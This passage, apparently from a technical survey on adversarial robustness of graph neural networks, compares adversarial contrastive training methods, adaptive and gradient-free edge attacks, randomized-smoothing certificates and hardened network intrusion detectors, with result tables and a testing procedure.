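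ARIEL, by Feng, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *ARIEL*, keeps the two random views and adds a third. Five steps of PGD search for edge flips and feature noise that make this view as hard as possible to match with the first. The attack may flip up to 10% of the edges and move each feature by up to 0.5. To save memory, ARIEL works on random subgraphs, usually of 500 nodes. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(Z^1, Z^2) + \epsilon_1 \mathcal{L}(Z^1, Z^{\text{adv}}) + \epsilon_2 \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(d_i, 0), \qquad d_i = 2\theta(u_i, v_i) - \theta(u_i, h_i) - \theta(v_i, h_i),$$

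where $h_i$ is the node's representation in the unaltered graph.

The last term is there because training sometimes collapsed. On Amazon-Photo, a network of products that customers buy together, the encoder could learn nothing. The term penalises two random views for resembling each other more than they resemble the original. If their similarity is 0.9 to each other but 0.7 and 0.8 to the original, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The justification is that two independently altered copies can't share more information with each other than each shares with its source. This is true of information on average, but not of every pair's similarity. For instance, two views that drop the same edge can match each other perfectly and still differ from the original. The term is therefore better understood as a heuristic, though it did prevent the collapse.

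Feng and colleagues tested ARIEL only against poisoning. After an attack on 20% of the edges and random masking of 20% of the features, it reached 69.1% on Citeseer, nearly four points ahead of the next best method. On Cora it was about half a point behind the best method.

Other early methods changed the inner attack. *Learning Robust Representation through Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2022) adapts Metattack, a poisoning attack that takes gradients through the training process, to raise the contrastive loss. *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* (2022) perturbs only the features, because searching for edge flips takes a lot of computation.

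### The loss of feature similarity

Training with adversarial views stops nodes with similar features from getting similar representations, a side effect that In and colleagues identified. Attacks tend to link nodes with dissimilar features, so a node's representation in the attacked view absorbs the features of these dissimilar neighbours. Training then pulls the node's representation in the clean view towards the attacked one.

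They measured this with an overlap score. Link every node to its $k$ nearest neighbours by raw features, and build a second graph in the same way from the learned representations. The score is the share of links in the first graph that also appear in the second:

$$\text{OL} = \frac{\left|A^{k\text{NN}(Z)} \cap A^{k\text{NN}(X)}\right|}{\left|A^{k\text{NN}(X)}\right|} .$$

With $k = 10$, a score of 0.4 means that on average four of a node's ten nearest neighbours by features are still among its ten nearest by representation. On Citeseer and a network of computer-science co-authors, adversarial training lowered GRACE's score at every level of attack.

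In the same experiment, however, adversarial training made GRACE more accurate. Losing feature similarity may still have limited the gain, since a node's own features are evidence that an edge attack can't change. In and colleagues also report that ARIEL does worse than plain GRACE on six networks in which linked nodes often belong to different classes, where features should matter more. In their results, it does worse on four of the six, and most of the gaps are within one standard deviation.

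### Why attacks link low-degree, dissimilar nodes

The claim about dissimilar features has a short derivation behind it. Take one GCN layer without its nonlinear function, and let the attacker link node $i$ to node $k$. As before, $\tilde d_i$ is the number of neighbours plus one. If we ignore a small change in the weight of the node's own features, its representation $z_i$ moves by

$$z_i - z_i^{\text{atk}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i + 1}} \left( \alpha z_i - \frac{x_k W}{\sqrt{\tilde d_k + 1}} \right), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\tilde d_i + 1} - \sqrt{\tilde d_i} .$$

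The factor in front is largest when the target has few links. Inside the brackets, the new neighbour contributes more when it has few links itself, and the difference is largest when its features point away from those the target already has.

Suppose $z_i$ has length 1, the target has two neighbours, and the new neighbour's term has length 0.5. Then $\alpha$ is 0.27. The representation moves by 0.38 if the new neighbour points in the opposite direction, and by 0.12 if it points in the same direction. With twenty neighbours instead of two, a new neighbour pointing in the opposite direction moves it by only 0.13.

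In and colleagues checked the prediction on a trained GRACE model. As predicted, the largest gradients of the contrastive loss fell on pairs of nodes with few links and dissimilar features. This result is for attacks on an ordinary GCN encoder, though, and the pattern can change with the defence. The effective attacks against the low-rank model in the previous section linked nodes that already had many links.

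### The four views of SP-AGCL

SP-AGCL, whose feature mask appeared in the section on features, tries to keep the adversarial view without losing feature similarity. One training step goes as follows:

1. Make two random views by dropping between 10% and 50% of the edges and features.
2. Take the similarity view, which links each node to the 5 or 10 nodes with the most similar features. It keeps the node features but contains none of the real edges except by coincidence.
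3. Compute the contrastive loss between the two random views and its gradients with respect to both adjacency matrices, and add the gradients.
4. Build the adversarial view from the first random view. Flip the edges with the highest gradient scores until the edge budget runs out, then apply the feature mask.
5. Encode all four views and take a gradient step on the combined loss.

That loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(Z^1, Z^2) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}(Z^1, Z^{\text{adv}}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}(Z^1, Z^{k\text{NN}(X)}) .$$

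The second term makes a node's representation robust to the attack, and the third keeps it close to those of nodes with similar features. Replacing $Z^1$ with $Z^2$ in these two terms made little difference. The weight $\lambda_2$ matters more. With $\lambda_2$ at 0.1 or 0.5, SP-AGCL did no better than ARIEL, and sometimes worse.

SP-AGCL picks all its flips from one set of gradients, whereas ARIEL repeats its search. On a co-authorship network of 34,493 physicists, with subgraphs of the same size, 100 attacks took 1.8 seconds for SP-AGCL and 7.5 for ARIEL. But because SP-AGCL chooses its flips all at once, it can't account for how they affect each other.

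The edge budget is also loose. In and colleagues tuned it between 10% and 90% and set no limit for individual nodes, so training may pull some nodes' representations towards a copy that belongs to another class. LR-BCD's local budgets would also work with a contrastive loss.

### Accuracy under evasion

For the evasion tests, In and colleagues trained every model on the clean graph and then measured its accuracy on an attacked one. The features-only row is for GRACE with an MLP encoder.

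| Accuracy (%) | Clean | 5% of edges | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GRACE | 82.1 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 51.5 |
| Cora, ARIEL | 80.9 | 79.1 | 70.3 | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Cora, SP-AGCL | 83.9 | 82.0 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 57.1 |
| Cora, features only | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Citeseer, GRACE | 74.9 | 74.0 | 70.4 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| Citeseer, ARIEL | 76.7 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
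| Citeseer, SP-AGCL | 75.9 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 60.6 | 65.6 |
| Citeseer, features only | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |

SP-AGCL improves on GRACE, and on Cora its lead grows from 1.8 points on the clean graph to 5.6 under the heaviest attack. Its 3.9-point lead over ARIEL on Cora is less informative, because SP-AGCL already led by 3.0 points before the attack. The SP-AGCL result at 25% also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

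Under heavy attack, though, ignoring the edges works better than any of these methods. SP-AGCL falls below the features-only model on both networks once the attacker flips 20% of the edges, and at 25% it is 6.1 points behind on Cora. On PubMed, where features alone give 82.4%, SP-AGCL is already behind at 5%, with 81.9%, and it drops to 72.8% under the largest attack. SP-AGCL is therefore most useful against small attacks on networks where the edges add a lot of information. On Cora with a 5% budget, for example, it is almost 19 points more accurate than the features-only model.

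The poisoning results look better. With 25% of the edges changed before training, SP-AGCL reached 65.0% on Cora and 69.6% on Citeseer, slightly above the features-only model in both cases. The similarity view can presumably counteract the misleading links while the encoder is training. In an evasion attack, the edges are changed after the encoder's parameters are fixed, so the similarity view can help only through its earlier effect on those parameters.

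Random edges did much less damage than edges chosen by an attack. When random additions doubled the number of edges in Cora, SP-AGCL still classified 76.1% of the test nodes correctly and GRACE 64.1%. ARIEL fell to 53.6%, so its adversarial training made it less robust to random edges than GRACE, which has no adversarial training. But on Citeseer, ARIEL did as well as SP-AGCL.

### An attack made for other models

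The attacked citation graphs were generated with Metattack and came from public files released with *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* in 2020, three years before SP-AGCL. The attack was therefore not adaptive, and it was designed for poisoning, not evasion.

The table shows a sign of this on Citeseer, where all three contrastive models do better with 25% of the edges changed than with 20%. An attacker with the larger budget could always have used fewer flips, so the 25% graph can't be the most damaging one available. SP-AGCL's accuracy under the strongest 25% attack is therefore at most 60.6%, not 65.6%.

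Both research groups tested GCA on Cora with 5% of the edges changed, so its results suggest how much an adaptive attack might matter. GCA's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 79.7% on the public Metattack graph, and from 79.1% to 61.6% in the adaptive tests of Guerranti and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact, since the splits differ and the adaptive attacker had about twice as many flips per test node. But a loss of 17.5 points instead of 1.8 is hard to explain by those differences alone. SP-AGCL's 82.0% at the same budget could similarly overstate its accuracy under an adaptive attack.

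The test nodes were also present during training. The split used 10% of the nodes to train the classifier, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, all in one graph, and the contrastive loss covers every node. The test therefore has the usual drawbacks of a transductive evasion test, though they are milder than with pseudo-labels because the contrastive loss contains no information about the nodes' classes.

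An adaptive, inductive test would be straightforward. PR-BCD and LR-BCD need no special changes because the gradient can pass through the classifier into the encoder.

### What the mask contributes

In and colleagues ran an ablation that separates the feature mask from the similarity view. It appears to use the poisoned graphs, since the results for the full method match those in the poisoning test. Every version includes the adversarial edge flips.

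| Accuracy (%) | Cora, clean | Cora, 15% | Cora, 25% | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, 15% | Citeseer, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge flips only | 82.9 | 64.8 | 50.6 | 70.6 | 63.3 | 55.3 |
| With feature flips | 83.4 | 60.5 | 48.0 | 72.5 | 63.8 | 52.6 |
| With feature mask | 84.0 | 68.8 | 52.0 | 74.4 | 70.0 | 64.1 |
| With similarity view | 83.8 | 68.4 | 64.7 | 74.5 | 69.7 | 68.6 |
| With similarity view and feature flips | 82.0 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 73.7 | 68.0 | 62.8 |
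| With similarity view and feature mask | 83.9 | 73.3 | 65.3 | 75.9 | 72.1 | 69.6 |

The mask improves results in every column. With the similarity view present, the mask adds 4.9 points on Cora and 2.4 on Citeseer under the 15% attack, but only 0.6 and 1.0 under the 25% attack. Flipping features in both directions usually made results under attack worse. These findings support using masks in contrastive training against edge attacks, although the ablation includes no attack that adds features.

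Under the heaviest attack, most of the gain comes from the similarity view, which on its own adds 14.1 points on Cora and 13.3 on Citeseer. The edge flips seem to contribute little by themselves. On the same poisoned graphs, plain GRACE scored 51.3% on Cora and 61.2% on Citeseer, compared with 50.6% and 55.3% with flips only. Different tuning could explain part of that gap, and adversarial training did help GRACE in the overlap experiment. Still, much of SP-AGCL's robustness to heavy attacks appears to come from the similarity view, which an edge attacker can't alter, and only a little from training on attacked edges.

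### ACGMAE: masks against joint attacks

The similarity view depends on trustworthy features. *Adversarial Contrastive Graph Masked AutoEncoder Against Graph Structure and Feature Dual Attacks* (Shen, Shen and Pan, 2025) addresses an attacker who changes both edges and features. Its method, ACGMAE, combines contrastive learning with a masked autoencoder, a model that learns by filling in missing data.

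The autoencoder replaces all the features of some randomly chosen nodes with a placeholder. An encoder turns the altered graph into representations, and a decoder tries to recover the original features from them. With $\tilde V$ as the set of hidden nodes and $\hat x_i$ as the reconstruction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{|\tilde V|} \sum_{i \in \tilde V} \big(1 - \cos(x_i, \hat x_i)\big)^{\eta}, \qquad \eta \ge 1 .$$

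ACGMAE adds three terms to it:

$$\mathcal{L}_F + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_E + c\,\mathcal{L}_C .$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the reconstruction loss after an adversarial feature mask. The method chooses the mask by the same rule as SP-AGCL, but uses the gradient of the reconstruction loss instead of the contrastive loss.
- $\mathcal{L}_E$ rewards the model for predicting the edges from the representations. On a poisoned graph, this also trains it to reproduce the attacker's edges.
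- $\mathcal{L}_C$ is a contrastive loss between the attacked graph and a similarity view. It also pulls neighbours together, but less strongly if they are likely to belong to different groups.

To set the strength of that last pull, ACGMAE clusters the representations and estimates how likely each node is to belong to each cluster. It then weights each pair of neighbours by how similar their probabilities are. With two clusters, nodes with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) get a weight of 0.99, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) get 0.22. A fake link between different groups therefore has less influence on the contrastive loss, though the encoder still passes messages along it.

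Shen and colleagues trained all their models on graphs that had already been attacked, so their experiments test poisoning and give no direct evidence about evasion. Metattack changed 25% of the edges. The feature attack, at a rate of 50%, added random noise from a standard normal distribution to every feature of the affected nodes. This noise is large but isn't chosen to mislead the model. On Cora, which has 1,433 features, the noise added to one node has a length of about 38, while a paper containing 20 of the words has a feature vector of length 4.5 if the entries are zeros and ones. Anyone inspecting the data would notice the noise, and it does not resemble the masks used in training.

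Under both attacks together, ACGMAE reached 74.6% on Cora, 72.6% on Citeseer and 65.7% on PubMed, beating the best competing method by 8.8, 3.2 and 2.9 points. SP-AGCL scored 65.2%, 69.4% and 51.8%, which confirms that it performs worse when the features are unreliable. The ablation adds the three terms one after another to a plain masked autoencoder.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Feature noise | Metattack | Both |
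|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, plain autoencoder | 84.2 | 71.7 | 72.9 | 65.7 |
| Cora, adding the adversarial mask | 84.1 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 67.7 |
| Cora, adding edge prediction | 84.3 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 68.1 |
| Cora, adding the contrastive loss | 85.0 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 74.6 |
| Citeseer, plain autoencoder | 73.2 | 61.1 | 69.6 | 59.9 |
| Citeseer, adding the adversarial mask | 73.7 | 64.2 | 72.2 | 66.8 |
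| Citeseer, adding edge prediction | 74.0 | 65.9 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| Citeseer, adding the contrastive loss | 75.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 72.6 |

Under the joint attack, the mask adds 2.0 points on Cora and 7.0 on Citeseer. On Cora, it helps more against Metattack than against the feature noise it was designed for. The contrastive loss contributes more than the mask in most of the results under attack, although the components were added in a fixed order, which may affect how much each appears to contribute. Accuracy improved with more weight on the contrastive term and fell slightly with more weight on the adversarial term.

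The edge attack in these experiments was weaker than the one in the public files. Under 25% Metattack on Cora, an ordinary GCN scored 66.4% here, compared with 47.5% in *Graph Structure Learning*. ACGMAE's 81.5% is therefore not comparable with the 65.0% that SP-AGCL scored on the public graph. Shen and colleagues report no features-only baseline. On PubMed, ACGMAE scored 75.5% when only the edges were attacked, about 7 points below In and colleagues' features-only model.

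## Testing a trained model with stronger attacks

Several of the experiments described so far tested one model with edge flips computed against another. Such tests are quick, but a defence can pass them simply because the attack was not designed for it. Accuracy is often much lower under an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defence.

### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by approach and chose seven to re-test, usually the most cited of their kind. They chose them before running any experiments. To test the defences fairly, they tuned each one for robustness without lowering its clean accuracy. They then designed attacks for each defence.

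Some defences were easy to get around. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes whose features have little in common, because earlier attacks tended to add such edges. An attacker who knows this adds only edges that the filter lets through. A first working attack took about half an hour to develop.

SVD-GCN, the low-rank defence from the section on spectral methods, took about three days. Gradients through its matrix decomposition are too unstable to guide an attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the decomposition, during the search only, with

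$$\text{LR}(A + \delta A) \approx \text{LR}(A) + \delta A \odot W ,$$

where LR is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, and $W_{uv}$ estimates how much of a change to the pair $u, v$ would survive the approximation. They then measured accuracy on the original, unmodified defence. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges brought it below 24%.

Adaptive attacks lowered the seven defences' robustness scores by 40% on average, compared with attacks computed on an ordinary GCN. When the attacker targeted the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. Soft Median GDC kept some advantage in some settings, as did GRAND, which randomly masks all the features of some nodes during training, but both gains were smaller than originally reported.

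No single altered graph exposed every weakness. The best attacks on SVD-GCN added links to well-connected nodes, while those on GRAND and Soft Median GDC deleted unusually many edges. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the most damaging graph for a model was the one designed for it. Mujkanovic and colleagues released their altered graphs as a quick first test. A defence that fails on any of them isn't robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed if the collection had not included graphs designed for it.

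The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues gives another example of gradients from the wrong model misleading an attack. Most of its attacks use a substitute model to choose flips. Against GRAND, the low-compute baseline that uses only degrees and features gave the best result in 26 of 30 tests, ahead of the gradient-based attacks.

### Little independent testing of adversarial training

None of the seven defences was adversarial training. Mujkanovic and colleagues gave three reasons for leaving it out:

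- Under poisoning, the modeller has no clean graph to start from. Adversarial training would perturb an already altered graph and might even reinforce the attack.
- An adaptive poisoning attack would have to trace each flip's effect through the whole training run, including all the attacks inside it, which takes a great deal of computation.
- Nobody had yet shown that adversarial training on edges worked, since the reported gains came from additions such as self-training.

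The reasons about poisoning don't rule out an evasion test, and the remaining reason is much weaker now that Gosch and colleagues have used GPRGNN to obtain gains beyond those from self-training. Still, the May 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues doesn't include an adversarially trained model either, and it excludes fully adaptive attacks and certificates. Most of the evidence on adversarial training therefore comes from researchers who were proposing their own defence or attack.

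An adversarially trained GPRGNN has no filter or repair step to get around, so an adaptive attacker can simply compute gradients through the model, as Gosch and colleagues did. The remaining concern is that their test attacks were longer runs of the attacks used in training, with the same loss and the same kind of gradient.

Mafi and colleagues, for example, tested the feature defence SepAT only with the attack used in its training. On an undefended GCN, ordinary PGD with the same limit on the size of the noise lowered accuracy on PubMed by 64.1 points, compared with 43.7 for their attack. SepAT's accuracy on PubMed would probably also have been lower under PGD.

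### How gradients mislead

Adding a whole edge can have the opposite effect to the one that the gradient predicts.

Take one GCN layer with a single feature and no trained weights. The target has value 1 and no links. The attacker wants to lower its score and considers linking it to a node that has value 1.8 and three links. With an edge of weight $p$, the target's score is

$$\frac{1}{1+p} + \frac{1.8\,p}{\sqrt{(1+p)(4+p)}} .$$

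At $p = 0$ the score is 1 and its slope is −0.1, so according to the gradient, adding the edge should lower the score. But adding the whole edge raises it to 1.07. At first, increasing the edge's weight dilutes the target's own value faster than it brings in the neighbour's, but this dilution slows as the weight grows.

Flips can also reverse each other's effect. Suppose the attacker has two such nodes to choose from, each with value 1.5 and three links. Linking the target to either one lowers its score to 0.97, so an attacker who judges each edge separately would add both. Together, however, the two links raise the score to 1.11 and make the prediction safer. This is because adding the second link reduces the weight of the target's own value from 0.50 to 0.33 and increases the neighbours' combined weight from 0.32 to 0.52.

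Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML by sampling possible edges at the same node, and found several cases of both effects for each node. They don't report what share of all edges behaves this way, so the experiment shows that misleading gradients exist on real graphs but not how much they weaken an attack.

In their attacks on single nodes, PR-BCD did better than their gradient-free search with one edge flip and worse with two or more. On Cora-ML, with up to ten flips per node, PR-BCD failed to change the predictions for 16 target nodes, while the search failed on only two. This fits the explanation that interactions between flips matter more as the number of flips grows. Although PR-BCD recomputes its gradients at every step, it can still get stuck on a mediocre set of flips.

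### A search without gradients

The evolutionary attack EvA avoids the problem by testing complete sets of flips. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use the following procedure with a global budget:

1. Draw 1,024 random sets of edge flips within the budget. Every flip has at least one end among the attacked nodes.
2. Apply each set to the clean graph, run the model and record its accuracy on the attacked nodes.
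3. Choose parents for the next round. For each parent, draw two sets at random and take the more damaging one.
4. Cut the parents' lists of flips at 30 random points and combine the pieces into new sets.
5. Replace about 1% of the flips with random new ones. Each new flip has at least one end at an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly.
6. Keep the most damaging sets, add the new ones and return to step 2, for 500 rounds in all.

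The attack needs only the model's predictions, and it can maximise the number of errors directly rather than a smooth loss. For a single target node, the attack uses the tanh margin, because accuracy is either 0 or 1 and doesn't show whether a change to the graph has brought the node closer to being misclassified.

These settings require about 512,000 evaluations of the model. A real attacker might not be able to make that many queries, but a modeller can run many evaluations at once by joining the altered graphs into one large graph. On PubMed, EvA was competitive with PR-BCD at running times under a minute. EvA kept improving with more time or memory, while PR-BCD hardly improved.

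Most of EvA's strength comes from scoring by accuracy. On an undefended GCN with a 10% budget on Cora-ML, a basic genetic search left an accuracy of 76.9%. Better-targeted replacements in step 5 alone lowered it to 68.8%, scoring by accuracy alone to 48.3%, and both together to 42.0%, compared with 58.5% under PR-BCD. The gap was larger for a GAT with a 15% budget, where accuracy was 39.9% under PR-BCD and 9.4% under EvA.

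On the much larger arXiv graph, the basic form of EvA did no better than PR-BCD. With a 1% budget, accuracy was 66.9% under EvA and 66.3% under PR-BCD. Akhondzadeh and colleagues then divided the attacked nodes into groups and attacked one group at a time, each time starting from the graph left by the previous attack. This lowered accuracy under EvA to 61.1%. Dividing the nodes also made PR-BCD stronger.

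### Adversarially trained models under EvA

Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran all three attacks on models adversarially trained with a 20% budget, using an inductive split of Cora-ML. The table gives accuracy under attacks with a 10% budget.

| Accuracy on Cora-ML (%), 10% budget | LR-BCD | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 64.4 | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| GCN, trained on PR-BCD | 69.4 | 64.1 | 49.1 |
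| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 62.6 | 57.9 | 42.2 |
| GPRGNN, trained on LR-BCD | 71.3 | 66.9 | 56.6 |

EvA, a gradient-free attack, lowers the adversarially trained GPRGNN's accuracy by ten points more than the gradient-based PR-BCD does, so the gradient-based tests overstated the model's robustness. They overstated the ordinary GPRGNN's robustness even more, so the gain from adversarial training is larger under EvA (14.4 points) than under PR-BCD (9.0 points). If adversarial training had only made the model's gradients useless to an attacker, the gain should have disappeared under EvA.

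The size of the gain is uncertain. Over five splits, accuracy under EvA had a standard deviation of 8.5 points for the ordinary GPRGNN and 4.7 points for the trained model. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also don't report a model that uses self-training alone, so their results can't separate the effect of the perturbed graphs from that of any pseudo-labels. At the same percentage, their budget formula allows nearly twice as many flips as the one Gosch and colleagues use, so these accuracies look worse when compared with the earlier ones.

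It isn't clear how the splits were balanced, either. Akhondzadeh and colleagues label the table of trained models as stratified, meaning each class supplies the same number of nodes, but elsewhere describe the same experiments as non-stratified. The results for the ordinary GCN match those in their non-stratified table, so the "stratified" label is probably a mistake.

EvA has no local budgets in this comparison, so the fair comparison is with PR-BCD. A version of EvA with local budgets lowered the ordinary GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 56.1%, compared with 64.4% under LR-BCD. But on PubMed with a 15% budget, accuracy was 61.0% under this version and 56.8% under LR-BCD, so neither attack is always stronger. Akhondzadeh and colleagues give no results for trained models under the local version. The 71.3% in the table is therefore only an upper limit on the trained GPRGNN's worst-case accuracy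 under local budgets, and a better search might lower it.

#### Training on EvA

Training on EvA, the stronger attack, brought little benefit. With a 5% test budget, a GCN kept 57.9% accuracy under EvA after EvA training and 56.3% after LR-BCD training. For GPRGNN, EvA training did slightly worse (60.9%) than LR-BCD (63.4%) or PR-BCD (62.9%) training. Since PR-BCD and LR-BCD also need far fewer evaluations, it makes sense to train on them and keep EvA for testing.

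#### Comparison with a structure-free baseline

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that, with a budget of about 5%, EvA can push the accuracy of many ordinary and robust models below that of an MLP. Soft Median GDC stays above the MLP until the budget reaches about 20%. They plot the MLP's accuracy but don't give the number, so it is hard to say exactly when the adversarially trained GPRGNN falls below it.

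The features-only model in the previous section scored 63.2% on Cora, a related network, also with 10% of the nodes labelled. Under EvA, the GPRGNN trained on LR-BCD scored about the same with a 5% budget (63.4%) and clearly lower with a 10% budget (56.6%). This comparison is rough and inconclusive because the two networks differ, but it suggests that adversarial training at most roughly doubles the budget an attacker needs, and that ignoring the edges would be safer beyond a modest budget.

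### Certificates from random edges

A robustness certificate guarantees that no permitted change alters a prediction, which an attack cannot prove. For certification, Gosch and colleagues used sparse smoothing, a method by Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann. It makes many random copies of the graph, deleting each edge with probability 0.6 and adding each absent edge with probability 0.01. The trained GNN classifies every node in every copy, and each node gets the class predicted most often.

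The method can give a guarantee because a clean graph and a slightly altered one produce many of the same random copies. Suppose an attacker adds one edge. That edge appears in 1% of the copies of the clean graph and is missing from 60% of the copies of the attacked graph. In the worst case, the GNN never votes for the original class when the edge is present. If the class had a share $q$ of the votes on the clean graph, with $q$ at most 0.99, its share after the attack is at least

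$$0.6 \times \frac{q}{0.99} .$$

This is more than one half if $q$ is above 0.825. So a class with 83% of the votes keeps its majority after any single added edge, including edges that no attack would find. By the same reasoning, a certificate against three added edges requires about 99% of the votes, and a certificate against five deleted edges requires about 96%.

Gosch and colleagues estimated the votes from 100,000 random copies at a significance level of 5%. Certified accuracy is the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. The table gives their results for Citeseer.

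| Certified accuracy on Citeseer (%) | No changes | Any 3 additions | Any 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| Soft Median GDC | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| GCN, trained on LR-BCD | 35.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| GPRGNN, trained on LR-BCD | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| GPRGNN, trained on PR-BCD | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

The trained GPRGNN models do best, and adversarial training again helps the GCN much less. These figures are for the voting ensemble, not the original GNN. The ordinary GCN classified 72.0% of the test nodes correctly on the clean graph, but its ensemble classifies only 38.3% correctly.

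The drop comes from the noise. Citeseer has 2,110 papers with an average of 3.5 links each. In a random copy, a typical paper keeps 1.4 of these and gains about 21 false ones. A model can score well under these conditions if it relies little on the links. An MLP, which ignores the links, would vote the same way on every copy, so all its correct predictions would have certificates against any number of flips. Without comparing the 70.7% with the result for an MLP trained on the same pseudo-labels, we can't tell how much of it comes from using the graph robustly and how much from ignoring it.

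These certificates also cover only three added links or five deleted ones in the whole graph, while a 25% budget for an attack on Citeseer's test nodes allows about 90 flips. However, adding three links to a single paper with an average number of links would nearly double that number.

#### Reducing the number of certified nodes

An attacker can also target the certificates. Akhondzadeh and colleagues adapted EvA to do this by scoring each set of flips on how many nodes still have a certificate. EvA can use this count directly, whereas a gradient-based attack would need a smooth substitute for the whole voting procedure.

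They attacked the ensemble of a PR-BCD-trained GPRGNN on Cora-ML, using less noise than in the Citeseer experiments and certifying against three deletions. With a 5% budget, certified accuracy fell below an MLP's accuracy, while the ensemble's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Under their settings, a node needs about 97% of the votes to be certified, so an attack that lowers its share from 98% to 95% removes the certificate without changing the predicted class. A modeller who checked only the accuracy on labelled nodes would not notice the attack.

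This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the certificates computed on the clean graph remain valid for up to three deletions and the attack makes far more changes than that. The attack still does harm, because the modeller has only the altered graph and can certify far fewer predictions.

### A test procedure

The following procedure tests a trained model against edge attacks, starting with the checks that need the least computation:

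1. **Structure-free baseline.** Train an MLP on the same labels and pseudo-labels as the GNN, and note the budget at which the GNN's accuracy falls below the MLP's. This check also catches models that are robust because they ignore the graph. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, no attack succeeded against the defence GNNGuard on the Chameleon network, because GNNGuard had deleted every edge. For attacks on features, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation as the baseline, since it spreads known labels along the edges and never uses the features.
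2. **Adaptive gradient attacks.** Run PR-BCD and LR-BCD against the final model, at several budgets that include some larger than the training budget. Try different losses, step sizes and starting points. If part of the model blocks or destabilises the gradients, replace that part during the search, but measure accuracy on the original model.
3. **Gradient-free search.** Run EvA with the same global budgets, and its local version with the same local budgets. For attacks on single nodes, try every possible flip around the target, keep the most damaging one and repeat. This greedy search was usually the strongest attack on single nodes in the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues. At each budget, report the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved, including attacks with fewer flips.
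4. **Certificate.** If the application needs a guarantee, compute certified accuracy for a stated number of additions and deletions. Report the ensemble's clean accuracy and the MLP's accuracy next to it.
5. **Several splits.** Repeat the training and the attacks on at least five random inductive splits, using the same splits for every model. Tune each model on validation data first. In one poisoning test by Ngo and colleagues, tuning the attacked model changed an attack's success rate by 15 points on average. Report the result for each split as well as the mean.

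## Applying the method beyond citation networks

In citation benchmarks, the attacker can usually add or delete any link. In many other applications, the attacker is more limited. For example, an intruder in a company's computer network can open new connections but can't remove other people's traffic. The attacks described so far also don't work with some models and node features. In either case, the inner step of adversarial training has to change.

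### Network intrusion detection

An intrusion detector can treat each endpoint of a computer network (an address and port) as a node and each flow of traffic between two endpoints as an edge. The features, such as duration and number of bytes, belong to the edges, and the detector labels each edge as benign or malicious. Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who has taken over a machine inside the network and cannot see the detector's predictions. This attacker has three options:

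- open harmless flows from the compromised machine to random endpoints
- open malicious flows to random endpoints
- bring in new endpoints that send harmless flows.

Training starts with 100 epochs on the clean graph. For another 100 epochs, the training set also contains copies of randomly chosen benign flows. Each copy keeps its features and benign label but connects two endpoints that have very few flows. Each flow is an edge that needs a full set of features, and copying real flows supplies plausible ones. An intensity setting, which rises from 1 to 5, controls the number of copies. The method doesn't use gradients to choose which edges to add, so it is closer to random edge addition than to a search for the worst-case graph.

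The clearest gain was on Menti, one of the five botnets that Galli and colleagues took from the CTU-13 traffic dataset. When the attacker added harmless flows, the ordinary detector found an average of 2.7% of the malicious flows, while the hardened one found 92.6%. The ordinary detector found every malicious flow in the clean graph, so its average must exclude that graph, and even the smallest attack, a single added flow, must have cut its detection rate to about 14% or less.

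Hardening the detectors worked best on Menti, but no hardened detector caught everything. Adding harmless flows remained the most damaging attack in nearly all the tests. Adding malicious flows often made the attack easier to detect, because large numbers of them form a recognizable pattern. New endpoints mattered only when the attacker added more than 100.

The hardened detectors kept their lead with up to 20 added flows or 1,000 added endpoints. Galli and colleagues conclude that training on mild perturbations protects against stronger ones. But training intensity is measured as a multiple of sample size and test intensity as a number of individual flows, so it isn't clear how much milder the training was. The test attacker picks targets at random. An attacker who trained a substitute detector could choose them by gradient, for instance with a version of PR-BCD that considers only new flows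 from compromised endpoints.

The F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, hardly changed on clean data. On CTU-13, it rose from 0.959 to 0.962. For one botnet, Virut, F1 was stable because the detection rate rose from 91.3% to 94.4% while precision fell from 97.9% to 94.7%. The test set has 6,469 malicious flows, so this means about 200 more detections, but also an increase in false alarms from about 127 to 342. An analyst who has to investigate every alert may not consider this an improvement.

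### Injected nodes with chosen features

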